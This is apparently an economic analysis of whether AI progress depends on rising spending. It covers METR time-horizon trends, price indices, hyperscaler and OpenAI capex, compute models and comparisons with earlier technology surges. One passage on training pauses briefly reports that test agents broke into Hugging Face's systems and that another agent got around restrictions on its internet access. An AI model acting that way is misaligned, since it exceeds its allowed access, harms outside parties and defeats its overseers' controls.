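METR's time horizon figures depend heavily on which models and tasks are included. The figure for 2019 onward comes from Poleg, who tracks METR's results. The others come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a new set of tasks.

| Models released since | Tasks | Doubling time, days | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | New set, later fit | 188 | 3.8 |
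| 2023 | Old set | 165 | 4.6 |
| 2023 | New set | 131 | 6.9 |
| 2024 | New set | 89 | 17 |

After two years, the pace in the last row produces a time horizon six times as long as the pace in the row above does. A later start leaves out slower years, so if the trend did speed up in 2024, 89 days is the more relevant figure. But people usually choose 2024 as the starting point because they have already seen the fast progress that followed. Switching to the new set of tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth over the same years, for mostly the same models. That raises the estimated growth rate by 26%, compared with the 40% acceleration that Epoch AI found in METR's older data.

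The most recent models have the most influence on these estimates and are the hardest to measure. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had a time horizon of 8.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, had a time horizon of 289 minutes, with an uncertainty range from 109 to 1,225. Based on those two models alone, the doubling time was 147 days, but given the range for Opus 4.5, it could be anywhere from 105 to 204.

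Some observers accept the faster pace but expect it to end. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers have been rapidly raising the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. That share can't keep multiplying once it is large, so the post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Popst makes a similar argument in a comment on the Alignment Forum, and adds that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI could have been much help to the researchers building it. If this is right, AI developers in 2024 were like fiber makers in the late 1990s, who had found an empty band of wavelengths and could fill it only once.

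The same argument comes up with each new jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether a strong result in early 2026 came from an increase in training compute too large to sustain. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the same possibility for Anthropic's Mythos model, but notes that the model's estimated training compute was close to the industry's longer trend.

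### A price index that falls in steps

The closest thing AI has to an efficiency metric is the price of a given level of capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates this price with a hedonic index, the method economists use for microprocessors. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token (a short piece of text) at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

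All of that fall came in 2025. From January to July 2026, the index rose by 0.05 (interval −0.19 to +0.28), whereas at the 2025 pace it would have fallen by about 0.5. These seven flat months are weak evidence of a plateau. Zhu's intervals come from resampling the listings on sale, so they don't reflect which months happened to bring important new models. The index moves in steps, and the three largest came in February, May and September 2025. If three such steps were scattered at random over the 18 months, all three would come in the first eleven about one time in five.

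The estimate also depends on the endpoints. Starting a month later lowers the yearly decline from 0.51 to 0.43, and ending a month later raises it to 0.73. In August 2026 the index dropped by about 0.4, more than in any earlier month, but Zhu had switched from archived price pages to live ones that month and nearly all the listings changed. After seeing the result, Zhu overrode a rule fixed in advance that would have kept August, and reports both versions. Leaving August out was probably right, because the drop largely reflects the change of source, much as part of the bend in the DNA sequencing curve reflects a change in the machines that NHGRI counted.

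Zhu also checked whether the capability scale was sound. Six of the ten benchmarks that link the scale together showed signs that models may have seen the questions during training. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but in one version of the index it cut the yearly decline from 0.75 to 0.35. This result calls for caution about any claim about the pace of AI progress, including Epoch AI's. The pace depends on the distances between models, so two scales can rank models almost identically and still give rates of improvement that differ by a factor of two.

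Buyers care about the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Zhu could not establish whether quality-adjusted prices per finished task had risen or fallen.

### Evidence that could settle it

More data of the same kind won't help us tell the outcomes apart while spending keeps rising. In the table of accumulated research, the technology is 2.7 times ahead in year 4 under every outcome, because the outcomes differ only in what happens afterwards. More or better data on the first four years would only make that figure more accurate.

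A slowdown would be quick to notice. The Epoch Capabilities Index follows its recent line closely, and if progress fell back from 14 points a year to 6, new record models would drop below Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval in a little over five months. But some slowdown is likely whichever outcome follows, so these observations would be more useful:

- After spending levels off, the price of a fixed level of capability either keeps falling at its surge pace, returns to its earlier pace or falls more slowly than that. Over a long enough period, these point to a rate change, a level shift and pull-forward respectively. The comparison needs a reliable price series from before the surge, and Zhu's headline figures begin only in 2025.
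- One developer's spending may level off while its rivals' keeps growing. If its models fall behind at the same budget-for-budget pace as its computing power, most of the recent speed came from spending. This is the approach that Gross and Sampat used with wartime research contracts, and it doesn't require the whole industry to stop.
- The share of computing power going to reinforcement learning will stop rising at some point, perhaps while total spending is still growing. If progress slows then, the new method brought a one-time gain.
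- Benchmarks that developers have not trained for may or may not speed up too. If they don't, the break of 2024 was largely a change in what developers worked on.

AI could also change research effort. In Jones's model, only faster growth in effort can produce a lasting rate change, and software that does research would add to effort even if the number of researchers did not grow. Globaia reports that a November 2026 assessment by METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. A doubling at one company could still be a level shift. It would be a rate change only if AI's contribution kept growing after the company's computing budget stopped growing.

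## How much of AI's recent progress depends on rising spending

The largest computing budgets are still growing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. Because there is no slowdown on record, any estimate of a slowdown's effect has to start from the components of growth: how many chips companies buy, what the chips cost and how fast algorithms improve.

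### Capex and OpenAI's plans

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 guidance, as of October | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 220 | 1.6 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 195–205 | 2.2 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 135–145 | 1.9 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170 | 1.4 |
| Total | 416 | 720–740 | 1.75 |

Charles Fitzgerald compiles these figures on his site, Platformonomics. The yearly totals come from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the company figures for 2025 from *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the guidance from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Other counts differ slightly, partly because some companies leave out equipment they acquire through finance leases. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* avoids this problem by using regulatory filings. It includes Oracle as a fifth company and finds that capital spending has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4 came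 out in 2023.

Some of the money goes to things other than AI. Amazon also buys warehouses, trucks and satellites, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the increase also comes from higher prices, especially for memory.

As recently as April, Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the company's latest cut, of $5 billion, followed delays in capacity it was expecting from other companies, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald thinks the companies' combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027. That would be a record, but growth would slow to 37% (from $730 billion to $1 trillion), half the rate of 2026.

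OpenAI rents most of its computing, so it doesn't appear in the table. Its spending plans have changed repeatedly. In September 2025 it expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030, according to Fortune (2025), though another report that month put the figure at $350 billion. It later spoke of more than $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments, then told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, as Fortune (2026) reported. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

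These figures mix commitments with plans and may not cover the same costs. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein instead added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. If spending rises from $50 billion to $184 billion in five years, it grows only 30% a year. New contracts would raise that rate and cancellations would lower it, but the contracts signed so far imply that spending growth will slow sharply.

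### What a flat budget would still buy

The table below divides the progress of leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 between higher spending and better performance per dollar. The growth rates are estimates by Pilz and colleagues, except for the last row, which is growth in performance divided by growth in cost.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| Performance, in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5 |
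| Number of chips | 1.6 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 |
| Power needed | 2.0 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, rising spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance. If the cost of the leading system stopped rising, its performance would double about every two and a half years instead of every nine months. A fixed supply of electricity would have nearly the same effect.

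Performance per chip grew faster than performance per dollar because the hardware cost per chip also rose, by nearly 20% a year.

The 1.3 figure could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.5, given the error margins that Pilz and colleagues report for performance and cost. It also leaves out the switch to less precise arithmetic. For systems owned by companies, performance grew by a factor of 2.7 a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.0 in whichever format was fastest, so the switch added about 10% a year. The move to lower precision can't continue for long, since some chips already work with 4-bit numbers.

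If capex levelled off, growth in the total stock of AI computing would take longer to slow because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out, companies would keep adding chips to those they already had. If capex had been growing 1.7-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.3-fold, the stock would be growing 2.2-fold a year. If capex then stayed flat and companies retired no old chips, the stock would still grow 1.7-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the fourth. The real stock roughly tripled in 2025, so its growth would have further to fall.

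The leading developers could also take a larger share of the existing stock of chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by performance. OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because the chips improved. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's stock and keep growing fourfold a year while that stock triples annually, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total, and worldwide capex would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth.

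Growth in training compute could slow sooner, even if budgets keep rising. Developers have been lengthening their largest training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data and trends, argued that this would soon stop, because a company that trains for many months falls behind on algorithms and products. She estimated that training compute would then grow 2.5 to 3 times a year instead of 5.

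The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise predicts that growth in training compute will slow substantially without continued investment, and that capability gains will then depend more on better algorithms. How much algorithms can contribute depends on whether researchers can keep improving them when their computing budget stops growing.

### Do better algorithms need more computing?

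Whitfill and colleagues assume that they do. They start with METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, $Y$. They treat it as some function $F$ of training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, $A$:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The second equation is Jones's model of research, with the computing used for experiments, $E$, in place of research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for diminishing returns to running more experiments at once. If $E$ grows steadily, $A$ soon grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast, and Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months. Suppose also that experiments and training keep constant shares of total research computing, $K$. Then

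$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\ln K}{dt},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research computing grew at steady rates from about 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if $\varepsilon$ was constant, so that $F$ is a power law. If $\varepsilon$ remains constant, growth in the time horizon stays proportional to growth in computing.

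To check that $\varepsilon$ is constant, they used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and fitted one slope, on logarithmic axes, to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude in training compute. The common slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups. They estimate $\varepsilon$ at 0.454 in their main analysis, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

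The points level off at the top, where the largest models do worse than a straight line predicts. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama models on the same data, so the largest had too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the $R^2$ to 0.949, but the points still levelled off somewhat.

A larger problem is that this check tests only the first equation. The algorithms within a family barely change, so the data can't show whether progress in algorithms depends on computing for experiments. The steady growth from 2019 to 2025 can't show this either, because research staff also grew roughly exponentially, and a model with staff in place of computing could fit just as well. The same problem makes a good fit to Wright's law weak evidence of learning.

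Whitfill and colleagues consider a version of the model in which both staff and computing matter. If OpenAI's staff continues to grow 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Computing still dominates because the model includes it in both training and experiments.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides a different kind of evidence for the link between spending and progress. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To look for the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements from a small model one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10, and others reported in the literature accounted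 for less than another factor of 10.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They estimate that, on a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

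If so, developers need growing computing budgets both to get the full benefit of algorithms they already have and to discover new ones. But the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, and the results for 2023 are extrapolations. The experiments also cover only the first stage of training, and much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which developers apply later.

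### From a flat budget to a slower time horizon

These estimates give a rough range for how capability would change if spending stopped growing. Pilz and colleagues cite 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute from 2018 to 2024. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year. The table assumes that growth in training compute slows to 1.3-fold a year, which means that training runs also stop getting longer, and that $\varepsilon$ stays constant.

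| Case | Training compute, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4.2 | 3.5 | 7 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | 1.3 | 3.5 | 12 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.3 | 1.26 | 38 months |

On these assumptions, rising spending and longer training runs account for 44% to 82% of the recent pace. The 12-month estimate could be anywhere from 9 to 16 months, because the interval around the 3.5 estimate runs from about 2 to 37. In the version that includes research staff, the time horizon would double about every two years if staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. But a company with a flat computing budget might well hire more slowly than that.

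Progress would take a few years to slow fully, because companies would still be adding to their stock of chips and leading developers could still increase their share of it. But even in the mildest case, the slowdown would be substantial. The range is wide mainly because nobody has measured how much algorithmic progress depends on experiments, and that dependence affects the size of the slowdown more than the exact rate at which chips get cheaper.

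### A forecast with a slowdown in it

Whitfill and colleagues applied their result to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. They assumed that performance per dollar would keep improving as before and that computing would continue to grow at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030. On these assumptions, OpenAI's computing grows at close to its old pace until about 2028, then slows. Models reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

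The delay is longer at 80% because models are further from the milestone when growth slows. If the time horizon still has to double $n$ times at that point, and the doubling time lengthens from $T_1$ to $T_2$, the delay is

$$n\,(T_2 - T_1).$$

If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, for example, each remaining doubling takes 7 months longer. The tasks models can complete at 80% reliability are shorter than those they can complete at 50%, so reaching one-month tasks at 80% takes more doublings.

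If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are even longer. When Whitfill and colleagues refitted the data with a curve that lets $\varepsilon$ fall as training compute grows, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, which should bring these dates forward. The July 2026 figure of $856 billion is about 2.4 times the $350 billion in the headline of the article that Whitfill and colleagues used, although the two may not cover the same costs. In their data, computing and the time horizon grew at nearly equal rates, so 2.4 times as much computing would make the time horizon about 2.4 times as long. That is 1.3 doublings, which would take about a year and a half at a doubling time of 14 months.

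But a larger total doesn't remove the slowdown, because the model depends on how fast spending grows. If OpenAI's spending grew 30% a year, as the contracts counted by Bernstein imply, and performance per dollar grew 1.3-fold, its computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of fourfold.

The acceleration since 2024 is harder to explain if progress is proportional to growth in computing. In METR's data, the time horizon has recently doubled in about half the time it took over the whole period since 2019. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Over the longer period, it grew roughly 3.3-fold a year if it matched the time horizon's growth. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of computing rose by about a sixth, while that of the time horizon doubled. The comparison is rough, since the fourfold figure includes computing used to serve customers and OpenAI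 may have put more of the rest into reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that new methods can change the pace of progress without a matching change in spending, at least for a while.

The main model also excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, but in the version with research staff, AI systems that do research would count as extra labor. If growth in computing fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labor would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to compensate. The number of human researchers could not plausibly grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers perhaps could. This version also assumes that labor can replace experiments, but AI researchers might achieve little without the computing power to run them.

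### Longer lead times

Growth may slow even if investors remain willing to pay, because larger projects take longer to build. Edelman and Anson Ho made this argument for Epoch AI in 2025. They think investors will scale up in steps of about tenfold and wait to see how each generation of models sells before paying for the next, with larger steps requiring longer waits.

| Investment in computing by one lab | Main thing to wait for | Lead time, years |
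|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 0.5 |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 |

Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. OpenAI's stock of computing was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, so a tenfold increase took about 2.9 years. An extra year would stretch that to 3.9 years and slow annual growth to 1.8-fold, and a second extra year would slow it to 1.6-fold. They estimate that these delays would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. This report's simple calculation gives 2033 or 2034.

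The size of the effect is a guess. Edelman and Ho call it plausible that lead times grow by only 4 months per tenfold increase instead of 8, although their main estimate is a year. Builders can also move faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the typical one or two years. And a lab can keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by diverting computing power from other uses.

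Spending has not slowed since they wrote. OpenAI's computing bill was on course to triple in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold growth they started from. But the projects that should take longest have only just begun, and Microsoft's delayed capacity is the kind of problem they had in mind. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 also implies slower growth. If the figure is 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

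### The slowdown predicted in 2022

Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, warned that growth in the computing used for AI could not last and that a slowdown "may have already begun". It cited the expense of training, a shortage of AI chips, and congestion in the data passing between processors when models are very large. CSET thought it almost certain that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's pace.

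ChatGPT came out later in 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. By March 2025, Colossus linked 200,000 chips, with hardware that cost about $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues cite 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute through 2024, two years after the warning.

CSET was right in the narrow sense that growth slowed. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing as a landmark model of 2012, which is growth of 5.3-fold a year. Over four years, growing 4.2-fold a year instead leaves computing lower by a factor of about 2.5. But anyone who had planned for computing to level off would have underestimated it by a factor of hundreds.

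CSET underestimated how much companies would pay. More money could ease all three problems by covering larger training bills, expanding chip production and paying for faster networks. The newer arguments for a slowdown have a similar weakness because they also depend on a guess about how much spending investors will tolerate, though the amounts are now much larger. Epoch AI estimated that capex at the five largest American spenders was growing about 70% a year while their operating cash flow was growing only 23%, so capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If the trend in Pilz and colleagues' data continued to June 2030, the leading system alone would need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power.

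## How the AI surge resembles and differs from the earlier ones

How the AI surge ends will depend largely on who is paying for it and why. The table compares the AI surge with the eight earlier ones.

| Technology | Who paid | What ended the surge | What improved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's rockets | US government | Apollo met its goal | Payload to orbit | Reversion |
| Wartime radar | Allied governments | The war ended | Power at short wavelengths | Level shift, probably |
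| Wartime aircraft | US government | The war ended | Labour hours per aircraft | Savings mostly went with the old models |
| Optical fiber | Telecom companies, largely with borrowed money | Overcapacity and the crash of 2001 | Capacity per fiber | Gain kept, closest to pull-forward |
| Semiconductors | Chipmakers, from sales | The crash of 2001 | Time between chip generations | Faster pace until 2014, cause uncertain |
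| Supercomputers | Governments and companies | Buyers stopped adding processors so fast | Speed of the largest systems | Level shift |
| DNA sequencing | A US agency and private investors | Public budget fell after 2002 | Sequence per dollar | Level shift or slow pull-forward |
| Bitcoin mining chips | Miners | Falls in the price of bitcoin | Hashes per joule | Level shift, with hash rate partly reverting |
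| AI | Technology companies, investors and customers | Still running | Training compute and time horizon | Unknown |

### Paying customers

Governments paid for Apollo and the wartime programmes and stopped once they had what they wanted, whereas AI companies have customers. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025 and expects about $35 billion for 2026.

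Anthropic's revenue now nearly covers its operating costs. Its operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million, or 4% of revenue, down from 184% a year earlier. Most of its reported net loss of $80.7 billion is an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least two thirds of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill went into training, research and internal use. Anthropic could therefore have continued research on that scale with little new money from investors.

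But Anthropic's revenue can't yet cover the growth it has planned. Its five largest computing contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, while its second-quarter revenue was running at $46 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts its commitments to cloud companies at $475 billion or more. Anthropic owes much of that whether or not it needs the capacity. Its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can leave at short notice. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic has just grown 14-fold in a year and may well double again, though it expects growth to slow.

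OpenAI depends far more on investors. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). It expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, so customers are paying for a little under half of its spending. Its forecast for that shortfall was $8 billion in early 2025, $17 billion later that year and $25 billion in early 2026. OpenAI expects a shortfall of $40 billion in 2027, but only if revenue triples to $105 billion. A July presentation put the total shortfall for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*).

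Investors have become choosier. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it went public in November 2026, while OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. OpenAI also had no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off of technology shares over debt-funded AI spending. Even Meta, which is very profitable, was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

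Some of the demand for chips also comes from money that chipmakers gave their own customers. In September 2025 Nvidia committed up to $100 billion to OpenAI, which agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief acknowledging that most of the money would go back to Nvidia. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares in a similar deal. If OpenAI's revenue disappoints, Nvidia and AMD could lose a customer and an investment at once. Still, Goswami cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that such deals could account for up to 15% of Nvidia's revenue by 2027, so the great majority of its sales would come from other sources.

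Much of the money for the AI buildout comes from businesses other than AI. OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue and Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue total about $81 billion, roughly a ninth of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026. Those four also sell AI services, but they can afford to build so much because of their income from advertising, online shopping and ordinary software. That makes them financially sturdier than the telecom companies of 2000, many of which had little besides their networks.

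Aquije Ballon and Ortiz Chavez, in *Are we seeing another dot-com moment?*, reject the comparison with the late 1990s on similar grounds. They split the returns on shares in large American companies into dividends, earnings growth and rising valuations. Rising valuations were the main source of returns from 1997 to 1999, especially for technology companies, whereas most of the returns from 2023 to 2025 came from earnings growth. But they found that companies now have substantially more debt relative to equity than in the late 1990s, so a disappointment could do more damage.

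Because AI has paying customers, its funding is unlikely to stop suddenly and completely, as Apollo's did. A bust is still possible, since fiber, semiconductors and Bitcoin mining all earned money from the market and went through busts anyway.

### A goal with no finish line

After astronauts walked on the Moon, NASA had trouble justifying more Saturn V rockets. AI has no comparable end point, because better models can do work that earlier ones couldn't, and people can use cheaper ones for more tasks. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November 2026 that the price of a token had fallen nearly 60% since May while usage climbed, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

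Rivalry adds to the pressure to keep spending. Goswami describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company does best by investing heavily whatever its rivals do, because falling behind could destroy it, while building too much would only cost it money. Chipmakers kept introducing new generations of chips through the 2001 crash for much the same reason.

This argument is weak because unlimited long-run demand can coexist with a glut this year. Internet traffic has never stopped growing, yet carriers in 2001 had no use for the capacity they had just bought. Even if rivalry convinces a company that it should keep investing, it may find that nobody will lend to it.

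### Slowing down without a bust

AI developers can also decide to slow down. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. In September, an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use, which it defined broadly. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

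OpenAI's spending nevertheless accelerated in the second half of 2026. A training pause can therefore slow progress without slowing the surge in spending, the reverse of what happened in DNA sequencing, where the budget fell and progress sped up. A single month-long pause delays later models by about a month, or by less if the company keeps adding computing power and running smaller experiments during the pause. It doesn't change the pace after that, because the company still has its chips and staff. A lasting requirement for longer safety testing would matter more, because the delay would recur with every model.

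Safety problems can also become financial ones. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said concerns about AI safety would keep the company from going public in 2026. By December two investors thought OpenAI might have to list at a lower valuation than it was seeking privately, unless sentiment about AI improved quickly.

Public opposition can also slow data center construction. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data center projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. They think political barriers could stop AI progress from accelerating even if the acceleration were technically possible.

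### What a bust would leave behind

Goswami's comparison of AI to the telecom boom is partly hopeful. He calls AI investment a "productive bubble" and says its infrastructure will very probably outlast the companies that paid for it, as unused fiber did. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey rejects this comparison in Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math* (2025). He argues that fiber lasts for decades, but AI chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so their owners have to keep reinvesting.

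Contracts support Frey's general point. In late 2026 customers were renting Nvidia's Blackwell chips for three to five years at a time. But old chips have held their value surprisingly well. Nvidia says customers renewing multiyear rentals of its Hopper chips, released in 2022, agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. However, Nvidia benefits if buyers believe its chips last, and a shortage can make old machines valuable.

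That shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus in November 2026. In NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, one executive said that multiyear rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% in a few weeks, though a tracker of hourly prices for one Blackwell chip recorded a drop of only 8.8%. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* offers an explanation that has little to do with demand for AI. New American rules had restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centers, so operators who had bought hardware for Chinese customers were looking for new ones. The hourly prices cover a period that began about a week before the rules were announced, so they can't show how much of the drop the rules caused.

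Most AI chips would probably keep running even in a severe glut. Suppose a B300, one of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, uses 2 kilowatts including cooling and networking, and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, or 20 cents for each hour the chip runs. The chip rented for $7.19 an hour after the new rules took effect. The rent could fall 97% and still cover the electricity bill, though staff and buildings also cost money. Many Bitcoin miners have a far thinner margin over their electricity costs. Owners of AI chips would go bankrupt long before it made sense to unplug the chips, and new owners who bought them at low prices could charge low rents, as happened with fiber.

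Chips left over from an AI bust would last only a few years. Suppose the world's AI computing power has been tripling every year, each chip lasts six years, and all buying then stops. Most of the chips would be nearly new, so only 4% of the computing power would disappear in the first three years. A third would be gone after five years and all of it after six. Researchers would have several years of cheap computing before somebody had to start buying chips again.

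The buildings and their grid connections would last longer and are the nearest equivalent to fiber, but an old data center may need an expensive refit. Frey notes that a rack of servers for training now needs 120 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 a decade ago. Trained models would also last, because anyone who holds the file can copy it and run it on whatever chips remain. Existing capabilities are therefore unlikely to be lost as the Saturn V's were, but the largest training run that developers can afford is much more likely to shrink.

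There is also less idle equipment than in 2000. Goswami reports that 85 to 95% of American long-distance fiber was unused at the peak of the boom. Anthropic reports in its filing that customer demand consistently exceeded its computing capacity. In Northern Virginia, the largest American data center market, less than 1% of rentable space was vacant in 2024. But many ordinary companies use less than half the capacity of the AI chips they own.

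### AI that speeds up AI research

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so AI is not the first technology to help improve itself. But a feedback loop strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips would be new.

The feedback seems to be growing, judging by the companies' own figures. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. The company's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by its models, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

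None of these figures measures research progress directly. More code is not necessarily better, and OpenAI's figure measures research inputs rather than results. Staff may also overestimate how much a tool helps them. In a broader METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures in a version of Jones's model of research. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

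$$r \times u \times k > 1.$$

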